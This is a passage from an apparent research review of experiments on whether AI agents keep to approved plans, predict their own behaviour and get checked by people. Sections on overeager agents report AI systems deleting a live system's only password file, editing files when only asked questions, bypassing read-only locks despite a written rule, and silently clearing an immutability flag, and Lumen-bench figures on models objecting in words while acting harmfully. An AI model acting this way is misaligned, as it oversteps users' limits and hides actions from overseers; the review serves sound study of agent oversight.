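Some of this decline would be expected even if the agent were equally reliable at every step, because longer plans have more steps that can fail. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, completes a three-step plan 73% of the time (0.9³) and a nine-step plan 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The observed rate for plans of about nine steps was 10%, which would require a probability of roughly 0.77 per step, so the agent also seems to have been less reliable at each step of a longer plan. The model may attend less to the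 plan as the record of actions grows, but longer plans probably also go with harder tasks, and every run was limited to 24 actions.

Another possibility is that agents reliably skip certain kinds of step. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) offers some support for this. The study checked 6,541 changes that coding agents had made in 268 public software projects against the projects' written instructions for agents. Average compliance across the 2,053 instructions that could be evaluated was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed some every time and others never. If agents treat the steps of a plan the same way, a long plan fails mainly because it is more likely to contain a step the agent never takes. This would be better for users than random slips, which could occur at any step, because users could learn which steps to check or enforce.

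Short plans have an unfair advantage in any such test because they commit the agent to less. A plan that said only "fix the bug" would pass nearly every time but tell the user almost nothing. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that an agent will stick to a very detailed plan, of the kind OpenAI asks Codex to write, simply because the plan leaves nothing undecided.

### Executors that enforce a plan's structure

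Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each planning mode, so that the software and not just the prompt determined what happened next. The predefined executor writes a full plan and follows it without replanning. The sequential executor carries out one step, checks the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary. The hierarchical executor assigns subgoals to separate workers. The search executor writes up to four candidate plans, carries out each from a fresh start, and uses a model to pick the best run.

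On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed 48% of tasks when it had the plan only as text and 92% with the search executor. On SWE-bench Verified, its success rate rose from 36% to 44% with the hierarchical executor. Both comparisons use whichever executor turned out best, which a user approving a plan wouldn't know in advance. The table also shows DeepSeek's other results.

| How DeepSeek worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
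|---|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan supplied as text | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Mode chosen by the model, enforced | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |
| Best mode in hindsight, enforced | 91.8% (search) | 44.2% (hierarchical) | 58.0% (search) |

Someone who has approved a list of steps probably expects the agent to follow it, roughly as in the third row. Enforcing the plan raised DeepSeek's score modestly on ALFWorld and barely on SWE-bench Verified, but lowered it by ten points on WebArena, where a fixed plan can't adapt to an unexpected page. Gemma, which did badly with plans as text, improved far more, from 15% to 52% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified. Enforcement seems most useful for models that otherwise lose track of what they are doing.

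The search executor reached 92% partly because it had several attempts, but those don't explain the whole gain. When Oota and colleagues let DeepSeek work without a plan three times and had a model pick the best run, it completed only 53% of the ALFWorld tasks. The method also needs a fresh start for each attempt, which is easy to arrange in a simulation or on a copy of a code project. But if an agent deletes a user's only copy of some files under one plan, it can't go back and try another.

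Enforcing a structure doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the plan. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had an average of 13.7 units of work, and the agent completed 2.0 of them within its limits, or about 16% of a typical plan. The hierarchical executor was still DeepSeek's most successful on that benchmark, so a user who had approved the whole plan might find the bug fixed but most of the plan not done. Sequential runs on ALFWorld completed 100% of their planned units, but only because the measure used the latest version of a plan that the agent could rewrite along the way.

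Oota and colleagues found that a plan's grade was a poor predictor of whether the agent succeeded. They had a model grade each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 without seeing the run, using a rubric adapted from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses specialised model judges to score an agent's goals, plans and actions separately. In one comparison, DeepSeek's plans for the general executor averaged 2.84 and led to success 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and led to success 91% of the time. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's grade and success never exceeded 0.18. A user may still notice that a plan has the wrong aim, but how competent it looks may not help them much in predicting whether it will succeed.

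Another way to enforce a plan is to treat it as a program. In *RunAgent*, Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a plan in ordinary language, picks out keywords for conditions, jumps and repetition, and runs one step at a time. It derives constraints from the task at the start and tests each step's output against the relevant ones. They included a FORALL keyword because, in their experience, a model told to do something to every item in a set usually does it to only some. In the log-cleaning task, an agent might compress thirty of forty old logs and report that it had compressed the old logs. A user, or a program that looks for one action per step, could easily miss that ten were skipped.

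RunAgent outperformed ordinary language models on planning puzzles and science problems, where a wrong step destroys nothing. When a step fails too many times, the system accepts a direct answer from the language model and moves on so that the plan can finish. This would be risky in tasks where a mistake can do damage. If the failed step was "check that the compressed files open", the user would presumably want the agent to stop and tell them.

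### Scoring compliance by phase

The second group studied a plan written by the researchers, not the model. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a research system for fixing software issues, running on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard instructions set out four phases. The agent finds and reads the relevant code (*navigation*), writes a test that fails because of the bug (*reproduction*), edits the code (*patch*) and tests the result (*validation*). Most runs used 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified under eight conditions, including the standard plan, no plan, and plans with a phase removed, added or moved.

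Software labelled each action with a phase. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the software's (kappa 0.99). Identifying an action's phase is evidently much easier than judging whether a whole run kept to a detailed plan, but a four-phase plan contains very little about any particular issue.

Liu and colleagues score compliance on three measures. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and T the set of phases that appear in the trajectory:

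- **Phase compliance (PPC) = |Φ ∩ T| / |Φ|**, the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out.
- **Order compliance (POC) = LIS / |Φ|**, where LIS is the largest number of the plan's phases whose first appearances follow the plan's order. Returning to a phase later costs nothing.
- **Phase fidelity (PPF) = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ T|**, which falls when the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't contain.

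The overall score is their geometric mean:

**plan compliance (PC) = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)**

A geometric mean falls further than an ordinary average when one component is low, so an agent can't fully make up for a bad result on one measure with good results on the others.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent began reproducing the bug at its first action, started navigating at its fifth, patched at its eighth and validated at its tenth. All four phases appear, so PPC is 1, and the agent added no others, so PPF is also 1. Three of the phases (reproduction, patch and validation) come in the right order, so POC is 3/4. The overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91, although the agent did not fix the issue. In another example, the agent also failed to fix its issue. It navigated, patched and submitted its work without reproducing the bug or validating the fix. PPC and POC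 are both 2/4 and PPF is 1, so the score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers both PPC and POC, so it lowers the score more than doing the phase at the wrong time.

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small carried out nearly all the phases in order but also took steps outside the plan, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan (its PPF was 0.99) but often left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy issues and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, as an experienced programmer might.

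Successful runs were more compliant than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, by a statistically significant margin. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. Successful GPT-5 mini runs were slightly less compliant than failed ones, because the model followed the full procedure only on the issues it was most likely to fail. Compliance alone is therefore a weak indicator of whether an agent is working well, and Liu and colleagues call strict compliance "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

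### Habit and obedience

A run can match a plan that had no effect on it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions, most Devstral-small runs still went through all four phases, and GPT-5 mini still followed some of them. The researchers suspect the models learned this workflow in training. A high score on the standard plan can therefore reflect both instruction-following and learned behavior, and changing the plan is the way to distinguish them.

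The agents often followed habit instead of the plan. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini frequently did it anyway. When the plan put reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small kept doing it before. Liu and colleagues see these agents as favouring an order that works over one that doesn't, which is a reasonable view in software repair. It is less reassuring for someone correcting a read-back, because a correction asks the agent to change what it was going to do. If a user deletes a step from a plan, the agent may well do it anyway, particularly if training has made the step routine. Compliance with the altered plans is a better guide to *f*, the chance in the earlier formula that the agent follows a correction, than compliance with the standard plan, and it suggests a lower value. It still isn't a direct measurement, because the researchers left a phase out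 of the instructions and no user told the agent to skip it.

The altered plans also show that a poor plan can do harm. Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, only slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but much more for DeepSeek-R1. Keeping the plan but removing its reproduction or validation step could be worse than having no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse without validation, which it normally used to catch its own faulty patches. DeepSeek-V3 also solved fewer issues when the plan added a sensible step, running the project's existing tests first, apparently because the long output led it to try to fix the test setup.

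DeepSeek-R1's results make poor plans look more harmful than they probably are. When the plan omitted the reproduction phase, the model produced malformed commands on 349 issues and repeated them until the run ended. It did the same on 413 issues when the only change was an added request for a summary at the end, which is unlikely to have made the plan worse for fixing bugs. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from the model's sensitivity to any change in its instructions.

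Still, a user who trims a plan to make it quicker could remove the step that would have caught an error. But removing the plan sometimes helped. Each model solved 11 to 34 issues without a plan that it had failed to solve with one. Repeated runs showed that most of these were luck, leaving 4 to 16 per model. In those cases, the standard plan had told the agent to reproduce the bug first, and the agent had written a faulty test and spent the run trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have been recalling a known fix from its training data.

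### Reminders

If a plan loses influence as a run goes on, repeating it may help. Liu and colleagues put the standard plan back into the agent's context every five steps. DeepSeek-V3's compliance improved, the other models' stayed about the same, and all four models solved more issues. With reminders, compliance in successful runs averaged 0.92 for Devstral-small, 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.75 for GPT-5 mini and 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1. Success also improved on the issues where repeated runs gave consistent results. Since three of the four models solved more issues without becoming more compliant, the reminders may have worked partly by bringing the agent back to the task. Liu and colleagues mention agents that would otherwise have drifted into unrelated folders.

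*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes a similar decline in a stronger coding agent. The agent tended to follow one trivial instruction less often as it wrote more code in a session. The length of the file containing the instruction, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference. Compliance may therefore depend more on how much work the agent has done since reading an instruction than on how much text surrounds it. For rules that must hold through a long session, the paper recommends small programs that repeat the rule at set points, backed by automatic checks on the finished code.

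Reminders take none of the user's time and would be simple to add to a plan mode, where the approved text is already in a file. But they can't prevent the agent from departing from the plan. And if the user missed a mistake in the plan, the reminders will repeat it to the agent every five steps.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, whose issues are harder and less likely to appear in training data, and found compliance 13% lower on average. Agents went back and forth between reading code and patching it, and often never reached validation. The 13% figure comes from only 31 issues, which the researchers selected because at least one model had solved each under the standard plan. Compliance may have been even lower on the issues that no model could solve.

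### Departures that would matter to a user

Both studies measure how far an agent's actions depart from a plan, but a user who approved the plan would care more about harm. Suppose the user has approved four steps for the log task: find logs older than a month, compress them, check that the compressed files open, and report the space saved. The table applies both methods to four possible runs, treating each step as a phase and any unplanned action as one extra phase.

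| What the agent does | Step-matching check | Compliance score | Consequence for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps, plus a look at the free disk space | Pass | 0.93 | None |
| Reports the saving before checking the files | Fail | 0.91 | Slight |
| Never checks the files | Fail | 0.83 | A damaged file may go unnoticed |
| All four steps, then deletes `logs/archive` to free more space | Pass | 0.93 | The auditor's files are gone |

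The worst run passes the check and ties for the highest score. That is acceptable for the measures' intended purpose, since Liu and colleagues were studying how agents solve problems, and extra actions are often useful in software repair. But the pass rate doesn't show how often agents break promises or whether users are safe. Users need to know how often agents take consequential actions that the plan didn't authorize.

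Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They built 500 scenarios in which a harmless request leaves room for an agent to go too far, and ran four coding agents on them about 7,500 times with permission prompts switched off. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and a file called `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted everything.

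Agents overstepped much more often when the request didn't state what they were allowed to touch. In paired tests that differed only in a paragraph setting out the scope of the user's consent, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. Other agents and models showed gaps of a similar size. Qu and colleagues consider the paragraph a flaw in a test, because it lets the agent match text instead of inferring limits. Such a paragraph is still useful to users, because a plan can include one. For example, adding "and delete nothing" to "compress the old logs" gives the agent an explicit limit. It remains to be tested whether such a statement works as well in a plan the agent wrote as in a request from the user.

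The software around the model mattered even more than the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the agent it ran in. Because Qu and colleagues chose scenarios that would tempt a careless agent, the rates in everyday work are presumably lower. The results still suggest that a pause during the work protects the user in a way that a single approval at the start may not.

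Neither of the two plan studies used the strongest models of late 2026, and better models may well track longer plans. They might also depart from plans on purpose more often, as GPT-5 mini did when it judged reproduction unnecessary. Lim and Neo (2026) tested newer models in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, but they studied whether the models respected limits rather than whether they followed plans. They cut off 100 real Claude Code sessions partway through and had GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro continue them, while another model played the user and supplied the results of commands.

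In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. All three models sometimes treated a question as an order and edited files, skipping the read-back. Kimi K3 did this about twice as often as the next most frequent model. Some of the models' edits changed only comments or notes. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied that the change was fully feasible and that it had already made it.

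In another scenario, the file the agent needed to edit was locked. With no rule about locked files, all three models nearly always found a way round the lock, which they may have taken for a fault. Lim and Neo then added a written rule to the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock completely. Kimi K3 still got round it in roughly one run in eight, in one case after describing the rule as a hard constraint. An explicit prohibition therefore works very well on some current models and only fairly well on others, which is a reason to enforce important limits in software.

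In one of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs without the rule, such a departure was hard to spot. After its first attempt to unlock the file failed, the model found a flag that someone had set to keep the file from changing. It announced that it would clear the flag on this one file and proceed, then worked through the remaining sixty messages without locking the file again or mentioning what it had done. Its commentary made the change look like a routine fix to a permission problem, so a user would have had to compare the commands themselves with what they had agreed to in order to catch the departure.

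## Experiments on what models say they will do

A trajectory can show that an agent departed from its plan, but not how much the plan revealed about the agent. To test this, researchers ask a model what it would do in some situation, then put it in that situation and compare its answer with its actions. They usually do the second step in a new conversation that doesn't include the question. For the log task, they might ask whether the model would delete or compress old logs if a user told it to clean them up, and later give the same model the instruction and the files. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, vary the design by asking models how they would behave if someone changed the input.

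How often a model does what it said it would do means little without a baseline. If a model deletes the logs in nine runs out of ten, its answer "I would delete them" will be right 90% of the time, but so will the same guess from anyone who has watched a few runs. One baseline is to guess the model's most common action every time, and another is to have a different model make the prediction. If the different model predicts just as well, the first model's statement contains no special information about its own behavior.

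### Predictions of short answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used both baselines in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict one property of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as the second letter of their answer when continuing a list of animals. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning. Before further training, they did about as well as the most-common-answer baseline. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

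Llama 70B, trained in the same way, correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's answers only 31.8% of the time after training on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, and more examples barely helped. The reverse test gave a similar result, with Llama predicting GPT-4o's answers 36.6% of the time. Each model therefore seems to have had some information about itself that the other couldn't learn from examples.

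This advantage held only for very short answers. The models couldn't beat the most-common-answer baseline when they had to predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out a short answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about, which it couldn't do for a long text. Predicting its behavior on a fifty-step task should be harder still. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

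*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Laine and colleagues that is closer to the read-back problem. They gave models scenarios in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked which rule the model would use. The models' predictions were only marginally better than chance. "Clean up the old logs" leaves an agent with a similar choice, since deleting and compressing both fit the request.

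### Stated views and later choices

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, used 1,225 pairs of questions to compare what models say with what they choose. In one pair, the first question asks whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the second casts the model as a summer-camp counsellor choosing between an individual obstacle course and a team challenge. Across 12 models, the two answers matched on 49% to 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent but still contradicted itself on about one pair in four.

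Some of these contradictions may not be real, since a person can value cooperation and still run an obstacle course one afternoon. GPT-4 wrote the situations, and two graduate students had to rewrite about 15% of them. Another 101 pairs test economics. In these, a model may define GDP correctly but misapply the definition to a car with new tires. That error would come from a lack of skill rather than insincerity, but it would harm a user just as much.

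Xu and colleagues also trained models to reverse their stated views and found that the models' choices shifted to match only poorly and unpredictably. Training on choices changed stated views just as erratically. A developer could therefore improve how a model talks about instructions without improving how it carries them out.

### Knowledge of one model or of AI agents in general

The largest of these experiments is in *Strangers to Themselves* by Blandfort and Pawar (2026). They tested twelve model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine sets of behaviours, such as caving to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy. For each behaviour, they measured how often a model did it under various conditions and asked for predictions of those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect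 match in pattern and 0 is none.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing its record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
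| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing those questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, more information improved predictions of a model's behavior, but asking the model about itself did not. Its answers appear to come from a general picture of how AI assistants behave. The frontier models had no clear advantage in predicting themselves. These results conflict less with those of Binder and colleagues than they appear to, because that study trained its models for the task and asked about single short answers, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many situations.

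Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent in the same situation. Users may therefore get a franker answer about where a plan could go wrong by asking how an AI agent could overstep it than by asking "Will you stick to this?".

Models look much better at predicting refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, and then sent the requests in a fresh conversation. Including paraphrases of the requests, the predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. But most of the requests were easy to predict, and accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on those that a model sometimes refused and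 sometimes answered. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions, so its ratings were little help in spotting errors.

Read-backs have the same problem, because users need them mainly for ambiguous requests, where the model's predictions of its own behaviour are least reliable.

### Agents predicting their tool calls and their success

Models can usefully predict their own next step, though a plan has to look much further ahead. In *SPORK* (2026), Qwen3-32B had to name its next tool call at the start of a response, and this predicted which tool it eventually used across five benchmarks. The aim was to save time by starting the predicted call while the model was still reasoning. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trained agents on their own runs to make such predictions, which improved their accuracy without making the agents worse at their tasks.

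Agents are poor at judging whether they will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would pass. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline paid contracts, gaining a dollar for a success and losing one for a failure. Their decisions were broadly consistent with the odds they had stated, but those odds were too high.

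On longer tasks, models can greatly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to estimate how likely another agent, built on the same model, was to solve each of 100 issues from SWE-bench Pro. Before work began, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the issues. GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were a little better than chance at ranking the issues by difficulty, and Gemini was barely better than chance. A confident tone in a plan should therefore be treated as almost no evidence that the agent will succeed.

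The two studies produced different results for what happens once work starts. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they progressed through 500 software issues. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell during 97% of runs, by nearly as much in failed runs as in successful ones. The difference may arise because Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record. Both results give little reason to expect that an agent will reliably notice a failing plan and return to the user.

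Kaddour and colleagues had more success when they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs in a finished patch instead of asking whether the patch was correct. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Asking for the weakest step in a plan might have a similar effect, but they tested the bug-finding wording only on finished patches.

### Statements made just before the action

In most of these experiments, the model had no memory of its statement when it acted, whereas an agent with an approved plan usually does remember the plan. Actions can also match statements much more closely when the statement comes immediately before the action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and write down a decision, such as "call" or "raise", before making each move. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a different move from the one it wrote in 0.7% of cases,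 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8% and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62% of responses that contained a labelled decision.

Wang also shows that researchers can easily overstate such a mismatch. A simpler program, which searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise", counted 22% to 26% of moves as contradicting the stated decision. The program often picked out an option that the model had mentioned and then rejected.

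The link between stating a rule and following it was weaker. In another test, Haiku had to estimate its chance of winning and the chance it needed to break even, restate a rule for choosing a move, and then decide. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even point at 16.7%. It correctly restated that it should raise if its chance of winning exceeded the break-even point by more than five percentage points, but then it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Nearly all such errors were too cautious, which suggests that Haiku was going by how the hand looked instead of applying the rule.

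In another run, Haiku misapplied its restated rule in 13.9% of decisions. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without qualitative caveats, cut that to 6.8%. Misapplying the restated rule accounted for a much smaller share of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, so the problem varies by model.

This suggests that a read-back should state decisions rather than principles. An agent that says "I will compress `logs/archive` and keep it" has little left to work out later. "I will keep anything an auditor may need" paraphrases the user's wish well, but the agent still has to apply it to every file, which is where Haiku went wrong.

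Users learn even less from general promises. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked agents how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then, in the same conversation, gave them a multiple-choice case from a regulated field and challenged their answer. In all 5,760 runs, across three open-weight models, another model rated the opening commitment as strong or absolute. In the standard condition, Gemma 4 still ended up breaking the policy in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%.

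Those violation rates are fairly low, but the promise didn't help identify the bad runs, because the good runs began with the same promise. A specific read-back can help more, because an agent that has misunderstood the log task may write "delete" instead of "compress".

### Why a fluent restatement is weak evidence

A model needs little more than the request to paraphrase it, but once it starts work, anything else it reads can lead it to do something different. An agent might restate the log task perfectly and later open a note saying that everything in `logs/archive` is safe to remove. The words "compress and keep" would still be in its context, but it might act on the note and delete the files instead.

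*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared how ten models judged proposed actions with how they acted. The models first judged actions such as permanently deleting a file, and could choose to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools. All ten chose to ask the user less often when doing the tasks than when judging the actions, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of that drop may be harmless, since a model doing the task can pick a milder action, such as moving the file to the trash.

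Equivalent versions of the same question also changed how often a model chose to act, by amounts ranging from 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written policy, they followed it almost perfectly, so the gap occurs mainly when requests don't state the limits of permission.

Pochampally also looked at what happened after the user replied. A plain "yes" settled simple permission questions 97.5% of the time but was far less reliable for questions that also asked the user to make a choice. If an agent asks whether it may go ahead and which folder to use, "yes" doesn't tell it which folder. A read-back that contains an unresolved choice can cause the same problem.

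A model's actions sometimes contradict what it says in the same response. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of models that can call tools, examined 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantive call. In 8.57% of them, the model refused or objected in words but took the harmful action anyway, so anyone reading only the text would have counted the case as safe. The rate was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1, and three other models made no such calls.

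*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that small search agents judged the evidence they retrieved mostly accurately, but their judgments had almost no effect on what they did next. Even after rating evidence as useless five times, the agents stopped searching and answered on at most 3% of questions. A rule that forced them to stop raised their scores, although persistence can sometimes be sensible.

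### Whether restating helps the model itself

Writing a restatement might improve the model's work even if no user reads it. In the earlier worked example, the agent misunderstood 10% of requests and lost 120 minutes each time. If restating the request cut the rate to 9%, it would save 1.2 minutes per request without making anyone wait, almost as much as the 1.4 minutes gained by the full read-back.

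*Rephrase and Respond* (2023) tested a prompt that tells a model to rephrase and expand a question before answering it. In a two-step version, one model rephrases the question and another answers it, given both wordings. Both versions improved answers on a range of short tasks. A question that seems clear to its writer can be ambiguous to a model, and rephrasing it may pick out the right reading before the model answers.

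Later experiments on related kinds of restating had more mixed results. Xu and colleagues had models state the belief guiding a choice before making it. Agreement between the models' choices and their separately stated views rose from 76% to 79% for GPT-4 and from 66% to 70% for GPT-3.5, but fell from 54% to 48% for the smaller ChatGLM3. The models could give a reasonable explanation for a choice that still contradicted their earlier answer. In Wang's poker games, Haiku's moves matched the reference strategy 60.6% of the time when it restated the rule, and 68.8% when the prompt also told it to apply the rule mechanically.

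A written plan is a longer kind of restatement, and in the runs by Oota and colleagues, DeepSeek's success changed little when it had one in its context. A wrong restatement could do harm if nobody reads it and corrects it. If the agent rewrites the user's vague "clean up" as "delete", for example, every later step starts from an instruction that is clear but wrong.

### From short questions to long tasks

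Most of these tests use a short question, a hypothetical choice or a single decision. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that answers about imagined scenarios do not necessarily predict how an agent will behave when carrying out a task. It compares these answers to a person's claim that they would risk their life to disarm a kidnapper.

An approved plan could be a better guide to what an agent will do than such answers, because it normally stays in the agent's context and serves as an instruction. It could also be worse, because it has to hold for dozens of steps, whereas Wang's players carried out each decision immediately. A closer test would give agents long tasks and compare each trajectory with both the agent's own plan and a plan for the same task that a different model wrote and the agent never saw. If the trajectory fitted both equally well,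 the agent's plan would have revealed only the steps any competent agent would take.

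## Controlled experiments on people checking plans and agent work

Even a plan that predicts the agent's actions perfectly works as a read-back only if the user checks it. In the earlier worked example, the user's chance of noticing a visible misunderstanding (*n*) had to be at least about 0.30 for the read-back to save time. Researchers can estimate a figure like this by giving people texts with known errors and counting how many they catch. Only a few have done this with agents' plans, so this section also uses evidence about other kinds of AI output.

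### Trust in good and flawed plans

The closest test is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people recruited online used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by current standards. It wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation, with no real money involved.

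The experiment independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they supervised its execution. Those who supervised approved or corrected every action, while the rest let the assistant run alone. Each of the four combinations had 60 to 64 participants.

He and colleagues asked every participant whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and scored each plan themselves from 1 to 5. They then calculated *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches quality:

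**calibrated trust = 1 if the user trusts a plan scored 5, or distrusts a plan scored below 5; otherwise 0**

A group's average is the share of people whose trust matched the score. Three of the six original plans were good and three had flaws, so a person who trusted all six without reading them would average 0.50. The four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51.

| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Calibrated trust, fixed plan | Calibrated trust, editable plan |
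|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | Two transactions in one step | 0.11–0.20 | 0.13–0.27 |
| 2. Credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 0.17–0.20 |
| 3. TV repair | A superfluous last step | 0.03–0.10 | 0.07–0.10 |
| 4. Alarms | None | 0.94–0.97 | 0.80–0.90 |
| 5. Flights | None | 0.84–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 |
| 6. Japan trip | None | 0.81 | 0.75–0.85 |

(Each range covers the group that supervised the execution and the group that did not.)

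People scored low on the flawed plans and high on the good ones because they trusted nearly everything. The groups with fixed plans show this most clearly, because everyone in them judged the same text. Their scores, converted back into rates of trust, show that about 87% trusted the flawed plans on average and about 87% trusted the good ones. A participant's distrust therefore gave almost no information about whether a plan had a flaw.

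These results don't show that *n* is close to zero, however, because none of the flaws was a misread request. The superfluous step in task 3 is to send the user the reservation number they asked for, and it counts as a flaw only because it matches none of the actions available to the assistant. In task 2, the plan with the missing step still led to a correct result in 72% to 78% of fixed-plan runs, so people had fairly good reason to trust it. In task 6, the plan was faultless and most people trusted it, which counts as correct under calibrated trust. But the assistant working alone from the fixed plan got the trip right 6% of the time, mainly because it picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

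The participants may just have been judging whether each plan covered what the user had asked for, which nearly every plan did. They might have done better with a plan that had the wrong aim, such as deleting logs that the user wanted to keep. The experiment does show that people can't tell from a tidy plan whether it will work. That fits Oota and colleagues' finding that a model's grades for plans barely predicted an agent's success.

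### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. They pressed "delete step" 394 times, more than "add step" (183) and "split step" (126) combined, although only one of the six plans had a step that needed deleting. He and colleagues then rescored every edited plan.

| Task | Plan score before editing | Plan score after editing | Success, fixed plan | Success, editable plan |
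|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| 2. Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| 3. TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| 4. Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| 5. Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| 6. Japan trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

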